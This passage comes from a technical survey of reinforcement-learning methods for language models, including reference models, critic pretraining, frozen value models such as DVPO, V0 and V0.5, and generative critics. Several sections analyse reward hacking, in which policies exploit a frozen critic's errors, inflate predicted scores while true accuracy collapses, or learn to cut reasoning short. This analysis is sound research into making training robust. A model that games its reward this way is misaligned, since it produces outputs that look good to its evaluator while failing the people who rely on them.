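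DPO's reference model does not prevent displacement, since it changes only the size of the step. Removing the reference model does not prevent it either. Meng and colleagues found that raising the target margin in SimPO, which has no reference model, lowered the likelihood of chosen responses. A supervised term directly opposes this fall in likelihood. In the example, CPO's preference term would improve by 0.35 but its supervised term would worsen by 8λ, so the total loss would rise for any λ above about 0.04.

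The effect of displacement depends on where the lost probability goes. In mathematics, where few responses are correct, several studies found that DPO made models worse. In open-ended chat, where many other answers are good, Meng and colleagues found that raising the target margin at first improved the win rate, even though the chosen responses became less likely. The win rate declined only when they raised the margin further.

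### Fixed data and online training

The offline results do not show that a policy can learn from its own responses without a reference model. Çağatan and Akgün tested this by training Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using RLOO and a learned reward model. One version had the usual KL penalty, and the other replaced it with a length-normalised bonus for randomness, the online counterpart of SimPO's objective.

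At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the KL version worked well, while the version without a reference over-optimised at every model size. At a tenth of that rate, the 1-billion-parameter model improved steadily, but it did equally well with the randomness bonus set to zero. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised at all six bonus strengths, and much tighter clipping did not prevent this. The bonus increases as the policy's responses become less likely, so it does not pull the policy back as a KL penalty does. These were single runs on one task, so chance may partly explain the odd result that the middle-sized model did worst.

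The online version also lacked SimPO's target margin, so it was not an exact counterpart, but the contrast suggests that much of SimPO's stability comes from training on fixed data. Training scores only responses in the dataset, so the policy cannot get a high reward for a strange response it generates. Çağatan and Akgün conclude that a reference model is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent over-optimisation offline, where stability depends on the learning rate, the margin and the model's capacity.

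Fixed data also complicate comparisons between SimPO and online methods with a KL penalty. If SimPO scores lower, the cause may be that its training data didn't include the model's own mistakes. In the summarisation experiment by Ackermann and colleagues, DPO and GRPO both had a fixed reference model, yet GRPO's win rate was up to 16 points higher. Training DPO and SimPO on fresh pairs from the current policy, labelled by the same reward model, would separate the effect of the data from that of the reference model.

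## Training the value model first and freezing it

Training the value model in advance addresses value estimates that are wrong or out of date. Two methods from ByteDance, VC-PPO and VAPO, train the value model first and then keep updating it alongside the policy. Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO) freezes the value model after training it and uses its predictions in place of a reward, so the policy can exploit errors in those predictions.

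### Why joint training can fail

PPO trains the policy and the critic together. Every policy update changes what the critic should predict, and the policy learns from advantages that the critic helps to compute. Errors in the critic may make the policy worse, and the critic then has to learn to predict the results of this new policy. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that a reward model does not create this loop because it stays fixed.

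The critic is often least accurate at the start of training. A common measure of its accuracy is explained variance, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than a constant, and negative for anything worse. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, report a PPO run on mathematics problems in which explained variance began at −32 and took 800 steps to reach about 0.55. At −32, the variance of the critic's errors is 33 times that of the rewards it predicts.

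A critic that bad adds noise instead of removing it. *EVPO* (2026) tests two remedies on the puzzle games Sokoban and FrozenLake. One ignores the critic for the first 25 or 50 steps and uses the batch's average reward as the baseline. The other trains the critic for 200 steps before the policy starts to learn. Both did better than ordinary PPO. *T1* (2026), a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, also trains the critic first, for one pass through the tasks, and sets its learning rate to 15 times the policy's. In trial runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, raising that ratio from 10 to 20 increased the critic's explained variance from −39 to 0.11.

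More training does not always correct a value model's errors. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) finds that PPO's value models, called critics, give nearly the same prediction throughout a response, even where the true chance of success changes sharply. *TPPO* (2026) measures such changes by finishing partial responses many times and counting successes. In one response, the false claim "The only solution is x=0" lowered the chance of success by 0.99. PPO's critics often failed to predict even whether the chance rose or fell between two points in a response, and further training did not reliably help.

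Researchers disagree about the main cause of the instability. Li and colleagues blame the policy updates. When they took 2 to 16 optimisation steps on each batch, the policy either lost almost all its randomness or became increasingly random. Taking one step per batch reduced both problems. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, put more blame on the critic's training data. Some recipes discard responses that hit the length limit. A critic trained without them learns the expected reward of finished responses only, and the policy can then leave more and more responses unfinished even as the average reward of finished ones rises. They therefore discard unfinished responses only when training the policy, and keep them when training the critic. They also give less weight to prompts with very noisy rewards, which can otherwise dominate the critic's updates.

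*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) concludes that critics are not inherently a weak point. Its critic predicts only values within the range of possible rewards, and it learns from the final rewards instead of its own later predictions. In tests on mathematics and on rubric-based rewards, joint training with these and other changes matched or beat methods that use group averages. Freezing the critic is therefore one way to avoid the moving target, but training can be stable without it.

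### Pretraining the critic in VC-PPO and VAPO

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, reported that when they used PPO to train a model to write long chains of reasoning, responses soon became much shorter and accuracy fell. The reward came from a rule that checked only the final answer, so it did not favour short responses. The researchers traced the problem to the critic, which they had initialised from a reward model, as InstructGPT's developers had.

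Reward models tend to give low scores to unfinished responses because they are trained only on complete ones. A critic initialised from a reward model starts with the same bias. Suppose a response's true value is 0 throughout and its reward is 0, but the critic predicts −0.6 at the start, −0.3 in the middle and 0 near the end. With λ = 1, the tokens at these points get advantages of 0.6, 0.3 and 0, although all three should be 0. The critic's bias alone makes early tokens look better than later ones, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that this pushes the policy towards short responses.

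Their method, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), removes this bias before the policy starts to learn. The supervised model generates responses with its weights fixed, and the critic learns to predict their final rewards. PPO then starts from this pretrained critic and keeps updating it with every batch, so the critic is not frozen.

VC-PPO also uses different values of λ for the critic and the policy. When λ is below 1, the critic's training targets mix the reward with the critic's own predictions, and the reward's share shrinks with distance from the end. At λ = 0.95, a token 100 places before the end gets 0.6% of the reward signal. VC-PPO therefore trains the critic with λ = 1, so that every token's target is the final reward. The policy keeps a λ slightly below 1, which makes its updates less noisy.

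The experiments used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and no reference penalty. With responses of up to about 8,000 tokens, PPO scored 5.6% on AIME problems, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. A version described as lacking separate λ values scored 29.4%. Its AIME results match those of a run with λ = 1 for both networks, so the drop was probably caused by noisier policy updates rather than by training the critic with a lower λ.

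The amount of pretraining also mattered. After 100 steps of policy training, the model scored 20.6% with a critic pretrained for 50 steps, 30.1% with 100 steps and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect overfitting at 150 steps, although differences of this size could also come from chance. The critic's error fell quickly at first and then slowly. They think the critic first learns the general range of rewards and only later learns which tokens help.

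*VAPO* (2025), from the same company, combines this approach with several changes from DAPO and other work. It pretrains the critic for 50 steps and adjusts the policy's λ to the length of the response. For a 1,000-token response, λ is 0.98, which raises the reward's weight 100 tokens from the end to 13%. The table shows scores on the 2024 AIME with one part removed at a time.

| Version | Score |
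|---|---|
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| Without critic pretraining | 11 |
| Without a separate λ for the critic | 33 |
| Without adjusting λ to length | 45 |
| Without clip-higher | 46 |
| Without equal weight for every token | 53 |
| Without extra imitation of correct responses | 54 |
| Without repeated responses to each prompt | 55 |
| Ordinary PPO | 5 |

Removing the pretraining caused the same collapse as in ordinary PPO, and the other six changes did little to prevent it. The drops from removing each change on its own add up to 123 points, more than twice the total gain of 55, so the changes depend on one another and their contributions cannot be added up. Full VAPO scored 60 to 61 in three runs, compared with 50 for DAPO, which has no critic.

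These results are good evidence for starting with an accurate critic. The evidence is weaker for critics that start from something other than a reward model, since pretraining here repaired a bias that the reward model introduced. The results also don't support freezing the critic. VAPO trained its critic at twice the policy's learning rate because, according to the paper, the critic had to keep up with changes in the policy.

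### How DVPO works

In *Lean and Mean* (2025), presented at ICLR 2026 as *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, Huang, Wang and colleagues proposed DVPO, a method that stops updating the critic altogether. They reason that people provide no new judgments once the preference data are complete, so training a reward model and then deriving a critic from it adds no information. DVPO therefore uses the preference data to train a value model directly. The team is different from the one behind χPO, and the method is unrelated to a distributional one also abbreviated DVPO.

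This "global value model" predicts the final reward after each token, which we write as Q. The last token of a response in the data receives the response's reward, and every earlier token receives 0. Training minimises a temporal-difference loss, which compares each prediction with the one that follows it:

loss = [reward at this token + γ · Q(next token) − Q(this token)]².

Here γ discounts later rewards, and γ = 1 means no discount. For the last token, the target is simply the reward.

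Suppose the data contain one pair of answers to the earlier question about Australia. "It is Canberra" is preferred and gets a reward of 1, while "It is Sydney" gets 0. All predictions start at 0, γ is 1, each word is a token, and each pass through the data moves every prediction all the way to its average target.

| | "It" | "is" | "Canberra" | "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
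| After one pass | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After two passes | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| After three passes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

On the first pass, only the last words have a useful target. On the second, the target for "is" is 1 in one answer and 0 in the other, for an average of 0.5. The token "It" reaches the same value one pass later, so the reward moves back one token per pass. In a real network, learning about one response also changes the predictions for others, so the process can be faster. But the targets for early tokens still depend on predictions that may be wrong. VC-PPO avoids this by giving every token the final reward as its target.

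The value of 0.5 reflects the data, which contain one good and one bad ending. For a policy that answers "Canberra" 90% of the time, the value of "It is" should be 0.9. To account for such differences, the value model also receives sample question-and-answer pairs from the policy it is evaluating. These samples concern other questions, but they might show that one policy answers geography questions more accurately than another. In principle, the program can supply new samples as the policy improves, so the predictions can change while the value model's weights stay fixed. This does not establish how well a model can evaluate a policy from a few samples.

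After this training, Huang and colleagues freeze the value model. The policy writes responses to new prompts, and the value model makes a prediction for each token. The program subtracts the batch's mean from each prediction, divides by the standard deviation, and uses the result as the token's advantage in PPO's clipped objective. In a batch with just the two answers above, "Canberra" gets an advantage of 1.73, "Sydney" gets −1.73 and the other words get 0. This step uses no separate reward model and trains no critic.

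Huang and colleagues train the value model on responses from several policies. *S3AC* (2026) gives some support for this. For a 35-billion-parameter model, a critic pretrained on responses from policies of different strengths was more accurate early in training than one pretrained only on the initial policy's responses, and the policy learned faster. The critics also had different amounts of data, which may explain part of the difference. Both critics kept learning during training, and the gap between them narrowed.

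### Are value models and reward models equivalent?

A lemma from Huang and colleagues supports replacing the reward model with a value model. It applies when no further human judgments are available and the reward and value models have errors of at most ε_R and ε_Q, respectively, on the same preference data. Under these conditions, the two models give policy updates that differ by a bounded amount, and the difference disappears as both errors approach zero.

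The proof shows that exact values contain the same information as exact rewards by converting a reward model into a value model and back. Given a policy and a reward model, one can calculate the value of every partial response. To recover the reward from exact values for a policy, one subtracts the average value after the next token from the current value, or, if the response is complete, simply takes its value as the reward.

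Values calculated from a reward model depend on the policy, so they have to be recalculated when the policy changes. PPO's critic does this during training by learning from new responses that the reward model has scored. These add no information about what people prefer, but they show how the current policy finishes its responses, so training the critic is not redundant even when the reward model never changes.

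The lemma avoids this problem by assuming that the value model is accurate for the current policy. If the value model is accurate only for the starting policy, the two approaches can lead to different results. Suppose a policy answers a problem directly half the time and works through it first the other half. Direct answers earn 0.7 when worded carefully and 0.5 otherwise. Worked answers earn 1 when the policy checks them and 0 otherwise. If the policy words half of its direct answers carefully and checks half of its worked answers, answering directly has a value of 0.6 and working through the problem has a value of 0.5.

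A value model frozen at this point will always assign a higher value to answering directly than to working through the problem. It also assigns a higher value to careful wording, so training leads to direct answers that earn 0.7. This improves on the starting average of 0.55, but the policy could do better with an updated value model. The value of working through the problem would then rise towards 1 as the policy learned to check its work, and the policy could switch to that approach. The frozen model's predictions were all exactly right for the starting policy, and the reward was correct too, so the shortfall comes entirely from out-of-date values. Giving the model new samples from the policy could prevent this, but only if its predictions adjust to them accurately.

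The lemma also measures both errors on the preference data, but training moves the policy towards other responses. The proof assumes the policy stays among responses the data cover. The inequality behind the chi-squared penalty shows how weak the bound can become as the policy moves away from the data. If a model's typical error on the data is 0.1 and the policy's average probability ratio to the data is 400, the bound on the model's average error over the policy's responses is 2, which is uninformative for rewards between 0 and 1. A reward model has the same weakness, but the two models can be wrong in different ways, so small errors on the data do not guarantee similar updates elsewhere.

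### A value that does not go out of date

There is one kind of value that stays correct as the policy changes. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models*, extend the formula for the optimal policy under a reference penalty to partial responses. The optimal probability of a partial response is its reference probability multiplied by exp(V) and rescaled, where

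V = log E_ref[exp(r(y)/β)],

and E_ref is the average over the ways in which the reference model would finish the response. This "soft value" depends only on the reference model, the reward and β. If these stay fixed, so does V.

In the example, suppose the starting policy is the reference model and β = 0.1. Multiplying V by β puts it on the same scale as the reward and gives 0.64 for answering directly and 0.93 for working through the problem. The soft value is higher for working through the problem because the exponential gives most of the weight to the best endings, which the policy can learn to choose. The optimal policy works through the problem about 95% of the time.

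DVPO's value model predicts the ordinary average reward, so this result does not justify freezing it. Choi and colleagues do not test a frozen value model. Their algorithm has no value network, and it replaces the reference with the latest policy after each iteration. Soft values may also be hard to learn at a small β, because rare endings with high rewards can account for almost all of the average. If the reward model scores those endings too high, the soft value will also be too high.

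### Values as a signal and as a baseline

A frozen value model's errors matter much less when it supplies only a baseline. The earlier policy answers "Canberra" 60% of the time, for a reward of 1, and "Sydney" 40% of the time, for a reward of 0. We measure an update by how it changes the log-odds of "Canberra" against "Sydney". Sampling "Canberra" changes them in proportion to 0.4 times its advantage, and sampling "Sydney" changes them in proportion to −0.6 times its advantage.

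With the correct baseline of 0.6, the two changes are 0.16 and 0.36. Weighted by the policy's current probabilities, they average 0.24. With a wrong baseline of 5, the changes are −1.6 and 3.0, but the average is still 0.24. The wrong baseline makes individual updates noisier but does not change their average direction. If the frozen model instead supplies the training signal and scores "Canberra" at 1 and "Sydney" at 1.2, the average change is −0.048, so training favours the wrong answer no matter how many responses are sampled.

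The cancellation requires a baseline that is the same whichever token the policy chooses. PPO with λ = 1 meets this condition, at least before clipping. Yuan and colleagues state that the policy's advantages can use any value function without adding bias, but their derivation cancels only the prediction made before the token. When λ is below 1, the advantage also includes predictions made after the token, and errors in those predictions can change the average update.

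DVPO computes a token's advantage entirely from the value model's prediction after that token. Subtracting the batch mean reduces noise but does not correct errors in the prediction. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes the critic in existing methods as used only to reduce variance. DVPO is an exception because its value model replaces the reward model, and the policy can exploit the value model's errors just as it can exploit a reward model's.

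The value model may even offer more to exploit, because it scores every token. Suppose it overrates responses that begin with "Certainly", although this word does not improve the final score. In PPO, the critic keeps training on the final scores, so its prediction for this opening would fall. A frozen model's prediction would stay too high, and the policy would keep getting credit for the word.

A policy can exploit a frozen critic even when the original reward is an exact check, as Han, Hu and Liu (2026) show in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*. Their models refine a whole response over several steps, and training adjusts the policy to raise a critic's predicted chance of success. Their method normally keeps updating the critic's final layers on newly checked responses. When they froze the critic completely, its prediction on the log-odds scale rose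 from about 3, which means a 95% chance, to over 80, while the true success rate fell from 78% to 0%. Unlike in PPO, the policy can follow the critic's gradient directly, which probably makes the critic's errors easier to find.

Li and colleagues took a critic from a PPO run with about 560,000 checked mathematics responses, froze it, and used it to train a 4-billion-parameter policy without further checks or a reference penalty. The critic's prediction at the end of a response served as the reward, and its earlier predictions served as the baseline. Among responses from late versions of the policy, the critic scored a randomly chosen correct response higher than a randomly chosen wrong one 96% of the time. When both responses were to the same problem, the figure was about 84%.

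The critic also gave longer responses lower scores, even when comparing responses to the same problem that were all correct or all wrong. When the raw score was the reward, the policy learned to stop reasoning. With the score corrected for length, the policy at first did better than ordinary PPO but then lost the gain. Li and colleagues therefore also set a threshold, giving a reward of 1 to responses that scored above it and 0 to the rest. These rewards matched the exact check on 93.4% of the 512 responses used to set the threshold.

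In three runs of 310 to 378 steps, the method with the threshold matched PPO trained on exact checks. A policy gains nothing by pushing a score further above the threshold, which prevents the most direct form of exploitation. However, a wrong response that scores above the threshold still earns a full point, so the policy could learn to produce such responses with longer training.

### DVPO keeps the reference penalty

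In their main experiments in the ICLR version, Huang and colleagues restrain the policy with a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.05, as well as the value model. The program keeps the reference model in memory along with the policy and the value model. DVPO removes the separate reward model and the training of a critic, but keeps the safeguard against moving too far from the starting model.

They also tried other penalty strengths with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model already trained to follow instructions. MT-Bench is a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10.

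| KL coefficient | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.50 | 37.5 | 41.7 |
| 0.05 | 7.72 | 39.2 | 42.6 |
| 0.10 | 7.73 | 38.6 | 41.0 |

The weakest penalty gave the best MT-Bench score, and 0.05 gave the best results on the other two benchmarks. All three settings did better than the starting model, so DVPO does not seem to need a precisely tuned coefficient. But no run used a coefficient of zero, so the comparison does not show what would happen if only the frozen value model guided the policy.

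### Results and savings

The fairest test of DVPO starts from base models and uses only public data. Huang and colleagues used 30% of UltraFeedback for supervised fine-tuning, 50% to train the reward model or the value model, and 20% for reinforcement learning.

| | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, supervised | 4.87 | 10.3 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, PPO | 4.98 | 11.7 | 11.1 |
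| Llama 3 8B, DVPO | 5.01 | 11.8 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, supervised | 5.22 | 10.4 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, PPO | 5.33 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, DVPO | 5.73 | 15.1 | 12.3 |

DVPO and PPO are effectively tied on the larger model, since their 0.1-point difference on Arena-Hard equals half of one of its 500 prompts. DVPO has a clearer lead on the smaller model. It also beat PPO 39.2 to 36.3 on Arena-Hard with the Llama 3 8B model that could already follow instructions.

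Huang and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs with different random seeds. With 500 prompts, the choice of prompts alone makes a score near 38% uncertain by about two points, and differences between training runs add to this. The 2.9-point lead is therefore suggestive at best. The results are stronger evidence that DVPO can match PPO in short runs than that it surpasses PPO.

The value model was only moderately accurate. The better of two held-out responses had the higher average prediction across its tokens in 67.9% of cases when the model was trained on preference pairs, and in 64.5% when it was trained on a reward model's scores. Guessing would give 50%. Comparing the responses' lowest or highest predictions instead of their averages was less accurate. In one example of feedback on single tokens, about whether Beijing is an island, the model gave a positive value to "not"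 in the correct answer and negative values to "is" and "an" in the wrong one. The accuracy figures measure whole responses, so they do not show how often such token values are right.

Training curves rose faster and more smoothly with DVPO than with PPO. The 8-billion-parameter model reached its best reward after about 810 steps, compared with 1,250 for PPO, and the 3-billion-parameter model after 450, compared with 600. A smooth curve is to be expected when the value model no longer changes, but it is not evidence against reward hacking, since the measured reward also rises smoothly when a policy exploits it. A better test would continue training with both methods well past these points and have people or an independent model judge the responses.

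The savings are easier to assess. The table gives memory per processor and time per step, measured on eight A100 processors.

| | Memory | Time per step | Steps | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 8B | 79.0 GB | 70 s | 1,250 | 24.3 hours |
| DVPO, 8B | 60.5 GB | 48 s | 810 | 10.8 hours |
| PPO, 3B | 41.4 GB | 23 s | 600 | 3.8 hours |
| DVPO, 3B | 27.5 GB | 13 s | 450 | 1.6 hours |

DVPO used 23% less memory than PPO for the larger model and 34% less for the smaller one, below the 40% given in the abstract of *Lean and Mean*. Total time fell by more than half, partly because training needed fewer steps. The totals exclude the time spent beforehand on training DVPO's value model and PPO's reward model.

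Much of this saving comes from no longer training a critic, and GRPO doesn't train one either. With a learned reward and a reference penalty, GRPO keeps three models in memory, as does DVPO. Unlike GRPO, DVPO needs only one response per prompt and gives each token its own feedback, but its policy learns from predictions that may no longer be accurate.

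## Value models that are told which policy they are judging

The value of an unfinished response depends on which policy will finish it. *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two language models, of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. Both must find the shortest distance from the point 1 + i to a complex number z, given that z − 4/z is purely imaginary. They begin with nearly identical algebra and correctly conclude that z lies on the imaginary axis or on a circle of radius 2. The larger model then uses geometry and gets the right answer, while the smaller one switches to trigonometry and makes mistakes. After the shared opening, the value is therefore close to 1 for the larger model and close to 0 for the smaller one.

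A value model that receives only the text has to give it the same value whichever policy is writing, so a frozen value model goes out of date when its policy changes. One remedy is to describe the policy in the value model's input and update that description, instead of the weights, as the policy changes.

DVPO's frozen value model already receives sample answers from the policy. Zhang and colleagues object that it may not distinguish policies whose responses begin alike. Their example is a strong argument against a value model with no description of the policy, but a weaker one against DVPO, because the samples cover other questions, on which a weaker model's mistakes may be visible. They did not test DVPO, so it is unclear how often the problem arises.

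### Predicting success from past results

V0 describes a policy using 256 earlier prompts, each marked as a success or a failure. From this record, it predicts the probability that the policy will answer a new prompt correctly. An embedding model first turns each prompt into 1,024 numbers that reflect its meaning. A small network called the adapter, the only part that training changes, converts these into 1,008 features meant to capture what makes a problem hard, such as the amount of arithmetic. The features then go to TabPFN, a model pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. Each past prompt is a row containing its features and outcome, and the new prompt is a row with the outcome missing. TabPFN predicts the missing outcome in a single pass.

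The training data come from policies of very different strengths, which creates a shortcut. Suppose half the policies solve 80% of problems and the other half solve 20%. Always predicting 50% gives an average log loss of 0.69. Predicting 80% or 20% from the record alone lowers this to 0.50 without using the new prompt at all. To discourage this, the researchers add a ranking loss, which compares two prompts attempted by the same policy:

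ranking loss = −log σ(s(solved) − s(failed)),

where s is V0's score before conversion to a probability. Raising all of a strong policy's scores by the same amount leaves the difference unchanged, so V0 can reduce this loss only by telling easier prompts from harder ones.

The ranking loss has a weight of 25%, and the ordinary prediction loss has the rest. With both, V0 scored a solved prompt above a failed one 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.6% without the ranking loss and 57.8% with the ranking loss alone. The ranking loss helped, but the shortcut seems to have been less of a problem in practice than in theory.

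### Accuracy compared with jointly trained critics

Zhang and colleagues compared V0 with ordinary critics while three models trained with GRPO on mathematics problems. Each critic had the same architecture as its policy and trained on new results after every step. The table shows how often each method scored a solved prompt above a failed one. Random guessing would give 50%.

| | 1.5B policy | 4B policy | 7B policy |
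|---|---|---|---|
| Critic, first pass through the prompts | 71% | 73% | 64% |
| V0, first pass | 89% | 89% | 88% |
| Critic, whole run | 84% | 90% | 83% |
| V0, whole run | 91% | 90% | 88% |
| Critic, prompts never used in training | 56% | 51% | 53% |
| V0, prompts never used in training | 71% | 69% | 69% |

V0's advantage was largest early on, when the critics had seen little data. The whole-run figures overstate how good both methods are, because the same prompts recur. Reusing each prompt's success rate from the previous pass would have scored 84%, 86% and 73%. On new prompts, V0 was right about 70% of the time, while the critics did little better than guessing.

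V0 also trained on results from these same runs, so the table doesn't show that the record alone is enough to follow a changing policy. Better evidence comes from a separate test, in which V0 trained on early versions of a policy, or on weaker models, and kept a stable accuracy on later versions or stronger models. But it needs a long record. Its accuracy was 54% with 32 past results and 59% with 128.

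V0 judges only the prompt, so it cannot evaluate a partly written response or assign credit to individual tokens. It was first used to decide how many responses GRPO should sample for each prompt, since a group whose responses are all right or all wrong provides no training signal. Each prompt gets between 2 and 128 responses, based on the expected number of wrong responses in groups that also contain a right one. For 16 responses, the expected number is 11.4 if the policy solves the prompt 10% of the time, but only 1.6 if it solves it 90% of the time, so hard prompts tend to get more responses. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 50.2% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 41.0% for ordinary GRPO and 44.6% when the rule used success rates from the previous pass instead of V0. On MATH 500, an easier test, using the previous pass's success rates worked slightly better than using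 V0.

### Combining the prediction with a few responses

A month later, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *V0.5*, used V0's prediction as part of the baseline. The average reward of a few responses is correct on average but noisy. V0's prediction has no sampling noise but may be wrong. V0.5 combines them:

baseline = w · m + (1 − w) · V,

where m is the average reward of k responses, V is the prediction, and each reward is 1 or −1. The ideal weight w would be the prediction's squared error divided by the sum of that error and the variance of m. Neither is known, so V0.5 uses 1/k for the variance, which is the largest it can be, and estimates the squared error as

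D = max(0, (m − V)² − 1/k), which gives w = D/(D + 1/k).

A gap of less than 1/√k between the prediction and the average counts as noise, so the baseline stays at V. Suppose V0 predicts 0.8, which corresponds to a 90% chance of success, and the policy generates four responses.

| Correct responses | m | w | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
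| 1 | −0.5 | 0.85 | −0.31 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.92 | −0.86 |

When all four responses are correct, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, while V0.5 gives each an advantage of 0.2 before scaling. When the results conflict with the prediction, the program samples more responses, two at a time, towards a target of about 16 − 1/D, which is about 13 if two of the four responses are correct.

In training runs with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, V0.5 learned faster than GRPO and DAPO on six mathematics benchmarks, and Zhang and colleagues report a final improvement of more than 10%. V0.5 also beat GRPO when V0.5 used a fixed group of four or eight responses per prompt and GRPO used 16. Both methods used the same total number of responses per update, so V0.5 trained on more prompts at a time.

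Several differences besides the baseline may have contributed to V0.5's better results. GRPO had a reference penalty with a strength of 0.001, and V0.5 had none. The penalty probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since V0.5 also beat DAPO, which normally has no penalty. V0.5's larger number of prompts could have helped regardless of V0. V0's training data also included earlier runs of the same Qwen3 model, apparently on the same problems, so its predictions may have been better than they would be for a new model or dataset. Training this version of V0 took about 40 hours on 128 processors, which is worthwhile only if many later runs can reuse it.

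### Learning from the policy's own responses

A value model can also get information about the policy from the policy itself, which takes less compute. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) introduces POISE, which predicts a prompt's average reward from the policy's internal states as the policy reads the prompt and writes a response. The predictor is a linear regression, so it can keep learning from recent responses with almost no extra compute.

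A baseline should not depend on the response whose reward it adjusts. If a response ends in obvious confusion, the model's internal states would produce a low baseline, which would cancel much of the penalty for the wrong answer. POISE therefore samples two responses per prompt and predicts each one's baseline from the other. In a test on mathematics, this raised average accuracy from 40.7% to 50.1%, compared with 49.3% for PPO with a full-size critic.

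With two models trained on six kinds of task, POISE's average scores were also 1.4 and 2.0 points higher than DAPO's. But RLOO, which uses no predictor, scored about the same with two responses per prompt as DAPO did with eight. This supports the idea that part of V0.5's gain came from training on more prompts.

The same principle may help explain why V0.5 failed to converge with only one or two responses per prompt. Zhang and colleagues blame random results that cause the formula to reject good predictions. In the example, however, one right and one wrong response would still leave the prediction with 78% of the weight. Another possible cause is that the baseline includes the reward of the response it judges. Zhang and colleagues prove that this biases the baseline by at most 1/√k for k responses. That limit is 0.5 for four responses but 1 for a single response, which is as large as the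 reward.

*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to individual tokens. Its critic receives a partial response together with other complete responses to the same prompt and their rewards. These show what a correct answer looks like and where the policy tends to go wrong. The critic's squared error was 0.08 in the first third of a response and 0.12 in the middle third, compared with 0.17 and 0.29 for a critic that received only the prompt and the partial response.

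They then used the critic to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 new responses. The table compares λ = 0.99, which relies mostly on the final reward, with λ = 0, which relies entirely on the critic's predictions.

| | AIME 2025 | MATH 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5% | 72.4% |
| GRPO | 19.0% | 79.6% |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0.99 | 17.3% | 78.9% |
| PPO, critic with other responses, λ = 0.99 | 16.6% | 79.8% |
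| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0 | 11.5% | 71.5% |
| PPO, critic with other responses, λ = 0 | 29.3% | 84.7% |

The better critic made little difference as a baseline but a large difference as the source of the training signal. The critic also had more information than the other methods, because it could use dozens of scored responses from earlier data to judge each new response. The program computed all the critic's predictions once, before the policy changed, so the policy could not find responses that the critic overrated. In a longer run with λ = 0, the policy could exploit such errors, as it can with DVPO. Manvi and colleagues leave repeated rounds of training to future work.

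### A critic that reasons before it answers

Shan and colleagues' generative actor-critic (GenAC) has the critic write out its reasoning before it gives a value. The program splits each response into segments of about 120 tokens. For each segment, the critic's prompt contains the problem, the solution so far, and the policy's size and recent average success rate. The critic assesses the problem's difficulty and any progress or errors, then gives a score from 0 to 10, which the program divides by 10.

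The critic first learns to imitate reasoning written by GPT-5, then trains with reinforcement learning while the policy is frozen. Its reward is 1 − (r − v)², where r is the policy's actual reward and v is the predicted value. This reward is highest on average when the critic predicts the policy's true success rate. If the policy succeeds 30% of the time, predicting 0.3 gives an average reward of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for predicting 0 and 0.30 for predicting 1. After this stage, the critic keeps learning alongside the policy, unlike V0.

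The description of the policy helped most before this training. It reduced GPT-5's mean squared error from 0.164 to 0.129, but the trained critic's only from 0.058 to 0.051. The description gives little more than the policy's overall strength, and a critic can learn much of that from the policy's responses.

### Do ordinary critics lack computing power?

GenAC's design follows from an earlier finding by Shan and colleagues. They tested ordinary critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, tuning the learning rate for each size, and found that the critics hardly improved with size and varied sharply across ten random seeds. The test compared the critics' predictions at about 14,000 points in the policy's responses with estimates of the true value, which they made by finishing the response 16 times from each point. Generative critics had lower errors at every size in the same test, improved steadily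 with size and varied less.

The explanation comes from complexity theory. An ordinary critic passes the text through a fixed number of layers and outputs a value. Under standard assumptions, a transformer used this way can perform only computations that can be done in a small number of parallel steps. Some value functions require a long sequence of dependent steps, so no such critic can represent them, however large it is. Writing out reasoning adds sequential steps and removes this limit, provided the reasoning can be long enough.

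This proves that some value functions are too hard for ordinary critics, but it doesn't prove that the values of mathematics solutions are among them. The proof uses specially constructed decision problems and concerns the value of the best possible policy, whereas a critic in training predicts the value of the current one. GenAC's critic also wrote only about 300 tokens per judgment, which may be far fewer than the theory requires.

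Other results point to different causes. The critic from Manvi and colleagues also predicts without written reasoning, yet its error fell by more than half when it was given other responses to the same prompt. Missing information must therefore account for part of the difficulty. Zhou and colleagues improved ordinary critics by changing how they were trained, and the policies' best scores were 15% higher on coding, 2% higher on mathematics and 9% higher on search tasks than with standard PPO. A critic can have all these problems at once, but these results make it harder to blame poor performance on a lack of computing power.

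### GenAC's training results and cost

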